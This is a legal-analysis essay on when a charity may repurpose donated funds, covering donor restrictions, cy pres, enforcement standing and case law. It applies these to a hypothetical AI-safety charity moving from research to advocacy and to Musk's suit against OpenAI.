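Larkfield could make the same argument, but Larkfield's critics would point out that the court qualified its ruling. The charity was free to change its plans at least as long as polio victims in the county received adequate care, and they did. The national charity had added new work while still meeting the need it had advertised, whereas Larkfield has cut its research staff from 24 to six. The court was also applying North Carolina law, so its decision doesn't bind a judge interpreting California's statute.

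An appeal can also cause trouble if it misleads donors about what the charity already does. In 1990 a New York appeals court allowed supporters of Israel to sue the Jewish National Fund for false solicitation, according to Brody. The charity's fundraising material showed a map of Israel that included territories acquired after the 1967 war, but for twenty years the charity had spent donations only inside the pre-1967 border. A dissenting judge thought the donors were merely "unsatisfied," because the charity had used the money for a purpose its charter allowed. Under the majority's approach, Larkfield would have a serious problem if its directors had privately decided to leave research before running one last campaign for the laboratory. MIRI ran less risk of this because it held no fundraiser in 2023, when it was changing its strategy.

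Other documents can override an appeal. According to NCCUSL's comments, whether a solicitation becomes part of a gift's terms depends on the circumstances, including whether a later document replaced it. A donor who read about interpretability on Larkfield's website but then ticked a box marked "where most needed" would struggle to claim a restriction. A thank-you email calling the gift "unrestricted" would carry less weight than the ticked box, because the donor had not seen it when giving. Larkfield may therefore owe different duties to two people who gave the same amount a month apart if it rewrote the page in between.

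### Letters, conversations and account books

Judges also look at the circumstances of a gift to interpret its words. In 1976 the Eppley Foundation, which was closing down, gave Coe College in Iowa seven Grant Wood paintings that the college had previously borrowed. The foundation's letter described the college as their "permanent home, hanging on the walls of Stewart Memorial Library." The college recorded the paintings as an unrestricted gift for forty years. In 2016 its auditors decided this was a mistake and reclassified them as restricted, which reduced the college's endowment by $5.4 million. The college then asked the courts to declare the gift unrestricted.

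In *In the Matter of the Application of Coe College* (2019), the college argued that "permanent" only distinguished the gift from the earlier loan. It pointed out that the foundation was experienced and could have set up a trust or forbidden a sale, but had done neither. The Iowa Supreme Court, in an opinion by Justice Mansfield, ruled against the college because of the rest of the letter. Four paragraphs dealt with a memorial to the foundation's founder, Eugene Eppley, which was to have a bust and bronze plaques, and only one dealt with the paintings. The court inferred that the foundation wanted the memorial and the paintings to stay together.

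Mansfield called the forty years of bookkeeping "noteworthy, perhaps," but the college still lost. The court put most weight on the donor's intent, and the books showed only how the college had understood the gift. The auditors' correction didn't decide the case either, because the court interpreted the letter itself. The same would apply to the $50,000 that the donor sent Larkfield after an appeal about research. The way Larkfield's accountant recorded the money would not remove any restriction the appeal imposed or create one that the documents lacked.

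Mansfield also reviewed four earlier disputes over donated art. The results show how unpredictable the interpretation of a few words can be.

| Wording | Case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership "vested permanently and inalienably" in the trustees | *Beland*, Massachusetts, 2000 | The trustees could not sell the paintings. |
| "permanent home, hanging on the walls of Stewart Memorial Library" | *Coe College*, Iowa, 2019 | The college had to keep the paintings. |
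| "for use only in the 'Parson Smith House'" | *Lord*, Maine, 1994 | The charity could move the painting after selling the house. |
| "permanent collection," in the museum's letter to the artist | *Rockwell*, Massachusetts trial court, 2017 | The museum could sell the paintings. |
| No express limit on sale | *Dennis*, New York trial court, 2007 | The museum could sell the works. |

The Maine court treated "for use only in" as a strong preference that created no legal obligation, even though the phrase looks more restrictive than "permanent home." The Rockwell decision depended on what "permanent collection" means to museums, which is objects that the museum has formally added to its holdings. The judge thought Norman Rockwell would have known this. A gift for "AI safety research" could raise a similar problem, because some people in the field use the phrase only for technical work on AI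 systems, while others include research on regulation. A court would want to know how Larkfield and the donor had used the phrase with each other.

The circumstances of a gift can clarify its written terms, but under UPMIFA they cannot replace those terms. If a Larkfield director assured a donor that her money would go to research and nobody wrote it down, the gift would not be restricted under the act, though the donor might still have a contract claim. Brody describes a 2002 case in which a California appeals court let a donor's breach-of-contract claim against the University of Southern California go to trial. The court rejected the university's argument that a court could not consider terms the parties had agreed to orally, but it did not publish the opinion as precedent.

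If FLI's roadmap was a written document, it was in a form that the law can recognize, because FLI and Buterin both knew of it before he gave. FLI later described the gift as unconditional, but that would not rule out a restriction, just as Coe College's accounts did not. But a plan can restrict a gift only if it limits how the charity uses the money, and Buterin's description of the roadmap suggests that it was very broad. Even if a court treated the roadmap as binding, it might find that the roadmap covers political campaigning about AI.

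### The purposes in the governing documents

Gifts with no terms are still subject to the charity's purposes. California courts apply this rule especially strictly, as the nonprofit corporation that owned Queen of Angels Hospital in Los Angeles discovered. The nonprofit had ties to an order of Franciscan nuns and had run the hospital since 1927. In 1971 it agreed to lease the building to a hospital company for 25 years, for at least $800,000 a year at first and $1 million a year later. It planned to spend much of the rent on free clinics in poor parts of the city. The attorney general objected, but the trial court sided with the nonprofit.

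In *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977), Presiding Justice Kaus reversed that decision. He held that the corporation could spend some of its assets on clinics, but could not stop running a hospital and keep the assets. He started from California's charitable trust doctrine, which covers all of a charitable corporation's assets. The hospital's articles also mentioned medical treatment and acts of Christian charity, which were broad enough to cover clinics, but Kaus thought every clause was written on the assumption that a hospital would continue. In support, he noted that the corporation had run a hospital for more than forty years, described itself as one to the tax authorities and asked the public for money for hospital purposes.

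Kaus was willing to assume that clinics for the poor would be a desirable use of the money, but the court was deciding what the articles authorized, not which plan would do more good. Larkfield's directors would likewise have to show that their articles allow the change, even if they could prove that advocacy works better.

Larkfield's articles do help them, because the articles name the reduction of AI risk and don't mention research. In a 1961 Illinois case that Brody describes, a corporation's articles gave its purpose as running "hospitals," and the court let it abandon the site where it had long operated. A lawyer for Larkfield's critics would emphasize the other half of Kaus's reasoning, that a charity's conduct and fundraising appeals can help bind it to a primary purpose. For six years, Larkfield raised money for research and did little other work. But Queen of Angels' conduct confirmed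 what its articles already implied, whereas the critics would be using Larkfield's conduct to narrow broad articles. That argument is harder to win, especially since Larkfield has kept six researchers and so hasn't abandoned research.

### Money already in the bank when the purposes change

A charity with narrower articles might try to solve the problem by amending them. This works for future gifts, but a Massachusetts case shows the difficulty with money the charity already holds. Hahnemann Hospital's founders set it up in 1892 to provide homeopathic care, and it built its hospital with money from a trust created by Mary Ida Converse. In the 1980s its board decided to sell everything to a for-profit company and become a grantmaker. In September 1985 it amended its purposes to include supporting other hospitals, running convalescent homes and "any activity that promotes the health of the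 general public."

In *Attorney General v. Hahnemann Hospital* (1986), Justice Abrams rejected the attorney general's argument that a charity could amend its purposes only to further its dominant original purpose, finding no such limit in the state's statute. But the court held that the board could not use the proceeds of earlier gifts for the broadest new purpose, even if the donors had given without restrictions. The board could use unrestricted gifts made after the amendment for that purpose, provided it was otherwise valid.

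The reason was specific to this hospital, whose by-laws incorporated the terms of the Converse trust and provided that no amendment would ever conflict with them. Abrams treated this as a promise to everyone who had given while it was in force, and described the connection between the hospital and the trust as unique. She also warned more broadly, though the court did not need this for its decision, that if a charity could amend its purposes and immediately spend its existing funds on anything charitable, the public could not be sure that donations would go to similar causes. Massachusetts later adopted the restriction on earlier gifts by statute, according to Brody.

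If Larkfield's articles had covered only alignment research and its directors had added advocacy, the Massachusetts approach would have limited its $6 million of unrestricted money to research, and only later gifts could have paid for the policy office. Brody cites a similar provision in California's nonprofit code, under which amending the articles does not in itself remove a trust from property the charity already holds. The same section lets a charity ask the attorney general for a ruling on whether that office will oppose a proposed change, which would be a sensible step before moving $6 million.

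Brody sets out the case for a more permissive rule that would let boards use existing unrestricted gifts for a new purpose. The argument is that donors who want restrictions can ask for them, and those who don't ask should understand that charities have to adapt. She adds that it is reasonable to assume a charity spends its unrestricted gifts first, so the old donors' money has probably already gone to the old purpose. This last argument is more convincing for a charity that spends what it raises each year than for one that built up large reserves from people who thought they were funding research.

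### Obeying a restriction while cutting the work

Even a clear restriction may protect much less than the donor expects, because money is fungible (one dollar can replace another). Another invented charity has an annual budget of $8 million and plans to spend $5 million of it on research. It will cover $2 million of that with a gift restricted to research and the other $3 million with unrestricted funds. Before the year begins, the board turns to advocacy and cuts the research budget to $2 million.

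| Spending | Original budget | Revised budget |
|---|---|---|
| Research, from the restricted gift | $2 million | $2 million |
| Research, from unrestricted funds | $3 million | $0 |
| Advocacy and everything else | $3 million | $6 million |
| Total | $8 million | $8 million |

The charity spends every restricted dollar on research, so it obeys the restriction and an auditor would find nothing wrong. Yet total research spending has fallen by 60 percent, and spending on everything else has doubled. Once the gift runs out, the charity could end research without breaking this donor's terms.

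The donor's gift may still achieve as much as before, even if she feels cheated. Under the original budget, the charity might have found $5 million for research without her, in which case her $2 million would in effect have paid for something else. Under the revised budget, there would probably be no research without her gift. But she has lost the larger program she thought she was joining, and if $2 million is too little to keep a useful laboratory running, her gift could now be worthless.

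The wording of a gift can prevent this kind of substitution. Brody recounts a 2002 Iowa case about a bequest to a regional Boy Scout council for the troops in one town, Oskaloosa. The will referred to the "additional assistance" the fund would provide and to making the town's troops outstanding compared with those in towns of similar size. The council set Oskaloosa's budget as if the bequest did not exist, and argued that it had complied because it spent more on the town than it received from the fund. The state's supreme court disagreed and required the council to use the money for the direct benefit of Oskaloosa's scouts or stop receiving it. A research donor who wants similar protection has to make clear that her gift must add to what the charity already spends. Even then, she and the charity may disagree about how much the charity would have spent without her gift.

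## When can a restriction be changed?

Larkfield has a $4 million grant restricted to interpretability research, but its directors would now rather spend the money on advocacy. They cannot remove the restriction by a vote, though they could if this were a board-designated fund. Section 6 of the model act UPMIFA gives them four ways to change it. The table is based on the text in the Colorado Code's *Release or Modification of Restrictions on Management, Investment, or Purpose* (2022), which includes the drafters' official comment.

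| Route | What can change | Test | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor consent | Any restriction | The donor agrees in a record, such as a letter or email | The donor and the charity |
| Equitable deviation | Limits on management or investment | The limit is impracticable or wasteful, impairs the fund's management, or no longer suits circumstances the donor did not foresee | A court |
| Cy pres | The purpose or use of the fund | The purpose or restriction is unlawful, impracticable, impossible to achieve or wasteful | A court |
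| Small, old fund | Any restriction | Same grounds as cy pres, and the fund is small and old enough | The charity, after notice to the attorney general |

Asking the donor for consent is the easiest route and the obvious one to try first, since Larkfield received the grant recently and knows who made it. The donor can drop the restriction or agree to a different one, but she cannot redirect the money to another charity, because for tax purposes she has already given it away. If a restriction came from an appeal that hundreds of people answered, Larkfield would have to ask each of them.

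Equitable deviation deals with how a charity runs a fund. If the grant agreement required Larkfield to keep the unspent money at a particular bank, and that bank got into trouble, a court could change the term without changing the research purpose. According to the official comment, donors commonly have a main purpose and, secondarily, a wish that the charity pursue it in a particular way. Larkfield's directors could argue that their grant's main purpose was to lower AI risk and that research was the donor's preferred way to do it. But section 6 allows deviation only for restrictions on management and investment. The requirement to spend the money on interpretability research restricts its use, so changing it falls under cy pres. Courts do not always distinguish the two doctrines. *Restricted Charitable Gifts*, by the law professor Susan Gary, quotes a complaint that judges can settle a case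 simply by choosing a label, because deviation is the more liberal doctrine.

The shortcut for small, old funds exists because a lawsuit can cost more than the restriction is worth. The model act suggests a limit of $25,000 and a minimum age of 20 years, but states choose their own figures. The North Carolina General Statutes require the fund to be worth less than $100,000 and more than 10 years old. The charity must write to the attorney general at least 60 days before making the change, and the attorney general can use that time to contest it in court. Larkfield started raising money in 2020, so none of its funds could meet North Carolina's age rule before 2030.

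The model act doesn't require a charity to tell donors when it uses any of the three routes that don't need their consent. The drafters thought notice was good practice, but relied on courts and attorneys general to protect donors' intentions. The Iowa Code does require a charity seeking cy pres to notify any donor, or person the donor has named to enforce the gift, who has the right to enforce it and has left an address.

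A community foundation is a charity that manages many donors' funds for the benefit of one area. Its governing documents usually include a variance power, which lets its board change the purpose of a gift without going to court. *The Buck Trust* (Dale, 1987) explains that community foundations adopted the power because they feared the "dead hand," donors' control over money long after their deaths. Larkfield has no such power, and adopting one now would probably not help with a grant it has already accepted.

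### What cy pres requires

Cy pres is short for a Norman French phrase meaning "as near as possible." In its classic form, it requires that the donor's specific purpose has failed, that the donor had a more general charitable intention behind it, and that the court find a substitute close to the original. The New York Community Trust (2024) notes that courts no longer apply "as near as possible" literally.

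The second element decided what happened to a park in Macon, Georgia, that a donor had reserved for white people. Georgia's courts concluded that the racial restriction had to be removed, then found that the donor had no wider charitable aim that could be pursued without it, so the land went to the donor's heirs. A Maryland court reached the opposite result for a nursing home whose donor had also imposed a whites-only rule. According to *Restricted Charitable Gifts*, the court removed the rule and let the home keep the gift, although the donor had named another charity to receive the money if the first gift failed.

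The Uniform Trust Code, a model law on trusts from 2000, loosened all three elements. Its cy pres section, which Maine adopted as *Cy pres* in the Maine Revised Statutes, adds "wasteful" to the grounds for finding that a purpose has failed. The code also no longer lists general charitable intention as a requirement, a change that Lopez (2009), in *A Revaluation of Cy Pres Redux*, considers more important. The drafters' comment explains that courts should presume this intention, so anyone who opposes cy pres must now prove that the donor cared only about the specific purpose. The drafters thought that most donors would rather have their money go to another charitable use than back to their heirs. The substitute only has to be consistent with the donor's charitable purposes. UPMIFA applies similar tests to funds held by nonprofit corporations such as Larkfield.

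A charity still has to show that the purpose has failed, and "impracticable" has no settled meaning. Tait (2018) cites a 1973 American Bar Association report that found "significant variance" in how impossible or impracticable courts required a purpose to be. She thinks little has changed since then. In the cases below, the courts' readings of the word range from strict to fairly loose.

### Anti-slavery money after slavery

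Francis Jackson of Boston died in 1861 and left money for three causes. He left $10,000 to trustees, among them the abolitionists William Lloyd Garrison and Wendell Phillips, for books, newspapers, speeches and other means to "create a public sentiment that will put an end to negro slavery." He left another $2,000 to help people who escaped from slavery, and $5,000 to Phillips, Lucy Stone and Susan B. Anthony to secure laws giving women the vote and other civil rights. Jackson's executor asked the state's highest court whether the gifts were valid. His heirs, who stood to gain if the gifts failed, argued against all three. While the judges were considering the case, the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery, and the heirs could add that the purpose of the anti-slavery gift had been achieved.

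In the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Edmund Jackson vs. Wendell Phillips & others* (1867), Justice Gray first asked whether each gift had been charitable when Jackson died. He upheld the anti-slavery trust because books and lectures were ordinary means of educating the public, and Jackson's wording suggested he hoped to persuade slaveholders to free people voluntarily. A trust that "looked solely to political agitation" and to changing the law would have failed. Gray suspected Jackson would have been glad to see the trustees break the law with the gift for people who had escaped slavery, but he upheld it because they could also spend it lawfully on food, shelter or buying people's freedom.

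The women's rights trust failed because its aim was "directly and exclusively to change the laws." Gray refused to say whether those laws ought to change. He reasoned that courts, which give charities special protection, could not give it to a campaign against the laws they were there to apply. Jackson's heirs later received a share of his estate that had been due to go to the same cause. His daughter Eliza Eddy eventually left Stone and Anthony sums matching what she had inherited from him, according to the court's 1885 opinion in *Bacon v. Ransom*.

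Gray then considered the heirs' argument that Jackson had wanted enslaved people freed, and now they were free. He answered that Jackson's immediate purpose was the moral education of the public and his ultimate object was to improve the lives of Black Americans, and that neither was complete. He relied on English cases in which a charity had outlived the problem it was set up to solve. When leprosy had almost disappeared from England, a court turned a hospital for lepers into a general infirmary. The closest precedent was Lady Mico's gift of £1,000 in 1670 "to redeem poor slaves." After Parliament abolished slavery in the British colonies, a court directed her fund to schools for the people who had been freed.

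The court sent the case to a master, an official who drew up a plan for the money. Four of the seven active trustees wanted to give part of it to the *Anti-Slavery Standard*, a weekly newspaper, and the rest to an organization that ran schools for freed people in the South. The other three wanted all of it to go to the schools. The master sided with the three. The newspaper sold at most 3,000 copies and largely campaigned for political measures, including equal political rights for Black Americans and the impeachment of the president. The master thought that funding the newspaper would do very little for the people Jackson had wanted to help, and that education was the next step after freedom. The court agreed, and also ordered the trustees to spend the $1,049.90 left in the smaller fund on poor Black people in and around Boston, with preference for those who had escaped from slavery.

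The trustees went on arguing. Four of them, including Phillips and Edmund Jackson, wanted to give the schools no more than $5,000 and spend the rest on winning Black men the vote, which they believed Francis Jackson would have preferred. Edmund Jackson wrote in a letter that the court had no right to decide how the money was spent. In *Attorney General v. Garrison* (1869), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court said that it could not reopen the plan and that the suffrage campaign was political and therefore not charitable, and it removed all four trustees.

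This case is somewhat encouraging for Larkfield's directors, because the court let money move from one method to a very different one for the same ultimate purpose. But what Jackson's original method targeted no longer existed, whereas Larkfield's researchers still have AI systems to study and a danger to reduce. The court also chose schools over campaigning, although campaigning was closer to what Jackson had paid for and his chosen trustees wanted it. It did so largely because of its narrow idea of charity. Charities today have more room to campaign, so a modern judge might choose differently.

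### The Buck Trust

Beryl Buck left most of her estate to charity in Marin County, California, where she had lived for forty years. Her will limited the money to the county's needy and to other charitable, religious or educational purposes there. When she died in 1975, her shares in an oil company were valued at about $11.7 million for tax purposes. In 1979 Shell bought them for $253 million. The San Francisco Foundation, a community foundation serving Marin and four other counties, was responsible for giving away the income. The will required it to spend that income in Marin, which Dale describes as the second-wealthiest county in the United States.

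In January 1984 the foundation's distribution committee voted on whether to use its variance power to spend some of the money in the other four counties. The vote was four to two in favor, with one abstention, but the power required a unanimous vote, so the foundation asked a court to apply cy pres instead. According to the San Francisco Foundation's *The Unique Challenge of the Buck Trust*, the foundation was under "tremendous pressure" from groups outside Marin and wanted to make grants where needs were greatest.

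The foundation argued that keeping to the will was "impracticable," "inexpedient" and "inefficient," because the trust had grown so much and people elsewhere needed help more. It did not claim that Marin had run out of good uses for the money. A year earlier, its director had written that worthwhile requests from the county exceeded the income available and would for at least five more years. One of the foundation's supporters, John Simon of Yale, added that foundations usually keep a fund's size in some proportion to the area it serves. He asked whether Buck would have wanted to be the exception if she had known how rich her trust would become.

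The trial began in February 1986, and Judge Homer Thompson soon excluded evidence about needs in other counties. The foundation could still try to show that its spending in Marin was inefficient, so its staff went to court to criticize grants that they had previously praised. Opponents called the list of these grants a "hit list." The charities on it were furious, staff morale collapsed, and in July the foundation withdrew its petition and resigned as trustee. Some local groups kept pressing for cy pres, so Thompson had to rule on it anyway. He held that it didn't apply, and found that Buck had wanted her money spent in Marin "irrespective of its value."

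Nobody appealed, so no higher court considered the efficiency argument. Dale thinks the foundation's lawyers knew that existing law was against them and hoped to change it on appeal, which makes it hard to explain why they gave up. The trust paid more than $12 million in court-approved legal fees. The newly formed Marin Community Foundation took over the trust in January 1987, according to its *Our History*.

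The Buck Trust and Buterin's gift to the Future of Life Institute each turned out to be worth at least twenty times an early estimate. Buck had written down a limit, and her trustee was still bound by it after the trust grew. As far as anyone has disclosed, Buterin had not written one down, and the growth of his gift did not create one.

### The Totton scholarship

In 1939 the University of Tennessee, following state law, refused to admit Ezra Totton to study chemistry because he was Black. He later earned a master's degree at the University of Iowa and left it $35,000 for a scholarship for "Black students majoring in the physical sciences, preferably chemistry." In 2023 the US Supreme Court ruled against race-based university admissions, and the University of Iowa concluded that it could no longer award the scholarship on Totton's terms. It asked a court to replace "Black" with "first generation,"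 meaning students whose parents had not been to college. The trial judge dismissed the request because nobody had shown conclusively that the Supreme Court's ruling covered privately funded scholarships.

The Iowa Supreme Court reversed that decision in *In re Ezra L. Totton Scholarship* (2026). Justice Mansfield, who also wrote the Coe College opinion, held that the restriction was impracticable because continuing the scholarship would expose the university to a serious risk of litigation with the federal government. The university didn't have to prove that the restriction was illegal. He cited an earlier Iowa case in which the court let a city move a memorial fountain and flower garden to another part of a park to make room for a redevelopment project, even though the city could have left them where they were.

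Mansfield was much stricter about the substitute. The university said its wording kept Totton's core purpose and merely removed the unlawful part. Mansfield replied that the wording added a new restriction, and that nothing in the record suggested first-generation students would have been Totton's second choice. The lawyer for Totton's estate had asked the university to return the check if it could not comply with the terms.

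The court sent the case back with guidance. Normally the attorney general represents the donor's intentions, but here the attorney general's office was representing the university, and nobody had represented Totton's. Mansfield told the trial judge to let an advocate for the donor's intent take part. The judge could consider the whole will and evidence about Totton's life, and could remove the restriction or send the money to another institution without it. Two of the seven justices agreed with the reversal but not the guidance. They thought the guidance was one-sided because it drew on material about Totton that was not in the trial record and that the university had had no chance to answer.

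### Has Larkfield's research purpose failed?

If the donor of the $4 million refuses consent, Larkfield's directors would have to persuade a judge that interpretability research has become impracticable or wasteful. They argue that nobody funds this research for its own sake, and that there is no point in paying for an answer they expect to come too late. The fountain case suggests that a purpose can be impracticable even if it is physically possible, and the Totton decision suggests that a charity can act on a serious risk without waiting for certainty. The directors could also argue waste, which was not an established ground when the Buck court ruled and which naturally describes spending $4 million on work that the people doing it expect to fail.

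The donor can reply, with good reason, that Larkfield still employs six alignment researchers who can do the work the grant describes. If each costs $300,000 a year, the money would last them a little over two years, so Larkfield can't claim to have more than it can use. *Restricted Charitable Gifts* uses the example of an endowment that far outgrows its program to illustrate possible waste, but Larkfield is not in that situation. The board's preference for advocacy would not justify a change either, since Gray wrote in 1867 that a court could not alter a workable gift for reasons of "policy or convenience." The donor would add that she knew when she paid for the research that it might fail, and that the board's more pessimistic forecast does not mean it has failed.

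On these facts the donor has the better argument, because the grant pays for research and research is still possible. Different wording could change that. If the grant agreement had said the money was "to make AI systems safe before they exceed human abilities," the directors' forecast would be directly relevant to the stated purpose. If the grant had funded research on one company's model and the company had cut off access, the purpose would clearly have failed.

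The directors could try to strengthen their case by closing the laboratory. The official comment in the Colorado Code gives some support for this, because its example of a restriction that a charity may change is a nursing scholarship at an institution that has closed its nursing school. In a New Hampshire case that Mansfield describes, Dartmouth College closed its golf course, and a trial court let it redirect a gift for the course's upkeep to its golf teams. But a judge might be less sympathetic if Larkfield had closed a working laboratory to free the money.

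Going to court would also carry the risks that the San Francisco Foundation faced. Larkfield's directors would have to testify, in front of their remaining researchers, that work they had advertised for six years was futile, and other experts would contradict them. Even if the directors proved that Larkfield could no longer make good use of the grant, the judge could send the $4 million to another interpretability laboratory.

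### Is advocacy a near substitute?

Even if the purpose has failed, Larkfield must show that advocacy is close enough to it. Advocacy and interpretability share a goal but almost nothing else, so whether advocacy qualifies depends on how broadly a judge describes what the donor wanted. Reducing the risk from AI would cover both, while finding out how AI models work would cover only interpretability. Jackson's case supports the broader description, since Gray looked past the lectures to the people they were meant to help. But under UPMIFA, courts must follow the purposes "expressed in the gift instrument," and a sentence limiting a grant to interpretability expresses no wider aim. Larkfield would need to find one elsewhere in the agreement or in related letters.

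There are also substitutes closer to the original purpose. The drafters' comment would let the nursing fund pay for other scholarships but not for a football stadium. By the same reasoning, a judge would probably consider other alignment research first, then technical work that regulators could use, such as the kind MIRI's governance team does, and a press campaign only much later.

Larkfield's donor, unlike Buck or Totton, is alive. The Restatement (Third) of Trusts, in a passage that Mansfield quotes, calls it "especially appropriate to consult the donor if available." This makes cy pres awkward for young organizations. If the donor supports the new strategy, she can consent, and if she has refused, her refusal is strong evidence that she would not have chosen advocacy. Cy pres is more useful to Larkfield for gifts whose donors have died or can't be found.

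### Should courts have more freedom?

Gary argues in *Restricted Charitable Gifts* that neither the donor nor the charity always represents the public's interest, and that courts should give more weight to public benefit when they decide whether to change a gift. *Beyond Donor Intent* proposes asking what a reasonable donor would accept, based on factors such as whether the change would increase the public benefit and how much time has passed. Gary also describes Alex Johnson's proposal to keep today's rule for roughly the first ninety years of a gift and apply a more expansive one after that.

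Lopez thinks the law has moved too far from donors' intent. He would reverse the Uniform Trust Code's presumption, so that a charity seeking cy pres would have to prove that the donor had a general charitable intention. He accepts that courts would then refuse more requests, but argues that charity as a whole would benefit and that clearer rules would reduce litigation costs.

People on Lopez's side often warn that donors will give less if courts can easily rewrite their gifts. In 1987, Dale knew of no data on this, but suggested finding out whether giving had fallen in Britain after the Charities Act 1960, which had brought "a quite dramatic expansion" of cy pres. English courts originally changed a purpose only if it was impossible to carry out. They relaxed that rule over time, and Parliament then relaxed it further. The Charities Act 2011 now governs charities in England and Wales.

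None of these proposals would clearly help Larkfield. Its gifts are only a few years old, so a rule that loosens restrictions over time would not help it, even though AI can change a great deal in a few years. A public benefit test would suit its directors better, but a judge would then have to decide whether research or advocacy does more to prevent a catastrophe, which is what the directors and their critics disagree about. Under Lopez's rule, Larkfield would have to prove that its donor had cared about more than interpretability. If it could show only that the research had failed, the traditional result would be to return the $4 million to the donor, who could then decide whether to spend it on advocacy.

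## Who can enforce a donor's terms?

Larkfield's directors could also spend the $4 million interpretability grant on advocacy without asking anyone. That would break the grant's terms, but a court would step in only if someone with standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim, sued them. Traditionally, the state attorney general could sue but the donor could not. Some states now let donors sue as well. The most prominent donor to try, Elon Musk, sued OpenAI in California and lost in May 2026 because he had waited too long.

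### The attorney general's role

Under the traditional rule, a gift is complete once the donor hands over the money. The charity then holds it for the public, and an attorney general acts on the public's behalf. A donor who could still sue over the money might seem not to have fully given it away, which is a problem if she has taken a tax deduction for it. The rule also protects charities from conflicting demands. If every donor could sue over a change of strategy, Larkfield might be sued both by donors who opposed its move away from research and by donors who thought the move was too slow. An attorney general can also decline to enforce a restriction when enforcing it would benefit no one.

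In practice the attorney general often does nothing. A few lawyers may be responsible for many thousands of charities, and they usually learn of a problem only when someone complains or a newspaper reports it. They also have little reason to take on a case like Larkfield's, in which nobody has stolen anything and the dispute is over whether a project counts as interpretability research. Sometimes the attorney general represents the party that wants to change the gift. In the Totton scholarship case, Iowa's attorney general represented the university, and nobody represented the donor.

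Two court decisions, four years apart, show how much states can differ. In 1986 the Carl J. Herzog Foundation agreed to give the University of Bridgeport, in Connecticut, up to $250,000 in matching grants for scholarships in medical-related education. The university spent grant money on nursing students, then closed its nursing school in 1991. The foundation alleged that the scholarship money had gone into the university's general funds, and asked a court to return it to its original purpose or send it to a local community foundation.

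In *Carl J. Herzog Foundation v. University of Bridgeport* (1997), the Connecticut Supreme Court held that the foundation could not sue, because it had not reserved the right to do so in the terms of its gift and the common law gave it no such right. The foundation argued that Connecticut's version of the statute that preceded UPMIFA let donors sue, since it allowed them to release a restriction. The court disagreed that the power to release a restriction included the power to enforce it. The statute's drafters had written that donors had no right to enforce restrictions, partly to reassure donors about their tax deductions. Because the foundation could not sue, the court never considered whether the university had misused the money.

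R. Brinkley Smithers, a recovering alcoholic, pledged $10 million to a New York hospital in 1971 for an alcoholism treatment center, which the hospital put in a Manhattan mansion. In 1995, the year after he died, the hospital announced that it would sell the building. His widow, Adele Smithers, asked about the money, and it emerged that the hospital had moved millions of dollars from the center's endowment into its general funds. The attorney general reached a settlement with the hospital, but Adele Smithers considered it inadequate and sued on behalf of her husband's estate.

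A New York appeals court let her suit proceed in *Smithers v. St. Luke's-Roosevelt Hospital Center* (2001). It held that the attorney general's power to enforce a gift was not exclusive, reasoning that a donor is better placed and more motivated to monitor the gift. The facts support this, since the widow's questions brought the transfers to light. But the result is odd beside the Connecticut decision, because a donor's estate could sue in New York while a foundation that still existed and had agreed its terms in writing could not sue in Connecticut.

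Legislatures have changed the rule in some places. The Uniform Trust Code lets the person who creates a charitable trust, called the settlor, sue to enforce it. This helps donors most where courts treat a restricted gift to a nonprofit corporation as a trust. Some courts, like the Florida court that feared "havoc," usually do not. An Iowa statute lets some donors of large endowment gifts sue, but a similar law would not help Larkfield's donor, whose grant was to be spent on current research.

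### How California came to let donors sue

Until 1964, California followed the traditional rule that only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust. The case about the college of osteopathic medicine changed that, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers (2026), in *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, describes how the law developed from there to the Musk case. The California Supreme Court allowed the three dissenting directors to sue because they had a "special interest" in the trust, and saw no reason why private lawsuits should not supplement the attorney general's work. The court worried about harassment mainly from the general public, whereas directors are few and are responsible for managing the charity. Justice Traynor also remarked that donors who direct their money to a particular charitable use have an interest in it, although the court did not need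 to decide that.

A state appeals court went further in 2005. The L.B. Research and Education Foundation had endowed a professorship in heart and chest surgery at UCLA to support basic research. If UCLA did not meet the terms, the money was to go to another California medical school. The foundation sued, saying that UCLA had taken the money but failed to appoint anyone qualified. UCLA argued that only the attorney general could sue, but the court disagreed. The foundation would not have got the money back even if it had won, so the court was protecting the foundation's interest in how the gift was used.

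The third edition of the Restatement of Trusts also supports donors. Section 94, from 2012, lists the settlor among those who can sue to enforce a charitable trust, whereas the second edition, from 1959, expressly said a settlor could not. According to the official comments, allowing settlors to sue respects donors' reasonable expectations and makes enforcement more likely.

OpenAI argued that California had never adopted the change. Gonzalez Rogers rejected this because California courts had followed the older edition and now routinely consult the newer one. Her reading is persuasive, but she is a federal trial judge interpreting state law. The state supreme court's 1964 decision was about directors, so the court could still take a narrower view of donors.

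### Musk's gifts to OpenAI

Musk's complaint was about OpenAI's move into commerce, not advocacy. He founded OpenAI in December 2015 with Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, as a nonprofit that would develop AI for the public's benefit. The founders wanted someone other than Google to build AI with general human-level abilities. They wrote that OpenAI would try to make its technology open source and would not exist for anyone's private gain.

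Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million, according to the January 2026 order. This included $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017, and $12.7 million for office rent between 2016 and 2020. Fortune (2025) put the total at around $45 million. Musk says he gave the money on the terms that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit. OpenAI's 2016 application for tax exemption mentioned no agreement with him.

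By 2017 the founders doubted that donations could pay for the computing power they needed. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever leaned toward a for-profit affiliate, while Musk suggested attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, "as its cash cow." In September Musk told the other three either to leave and do something on their own or to continue OpenAI as a nonprofit, and said he would stop funding it until they made a firm commitment. Altman replied the next day, "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Brockman sent a similar assurance through a board member who worked for Musk.

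But in his private notes from that autumn, Brockman wrote that he could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they became a company three months later, "then it was a lie." He also thought it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from" Musk. Musk left the board in February 2018 but kept paying OpenAI's rent.

These emails are better evidence of deception than of a restriction. Musk had given most of the money by then, and an assurance in September 2017 cannot have set the terms of a gift made in 2016. It could have affected only his later payments, which totaled just under $10 million from the time he left the board. To show that the earlier gifts were restricted, he needed evidence of what he and OpenAI had agreed at the start.

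In 2018, Microsoft's chief technology officer wondered in an email whether OpenAI's big donors knew about its commercial plans. He could not imagine that they had funded an open project so that it could build a closed, for-profit one. OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary that limited investors' returns in March 2019, and moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into it. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and $2 billion in 2021, and agreed in January 2023 to invest another $10 billion.

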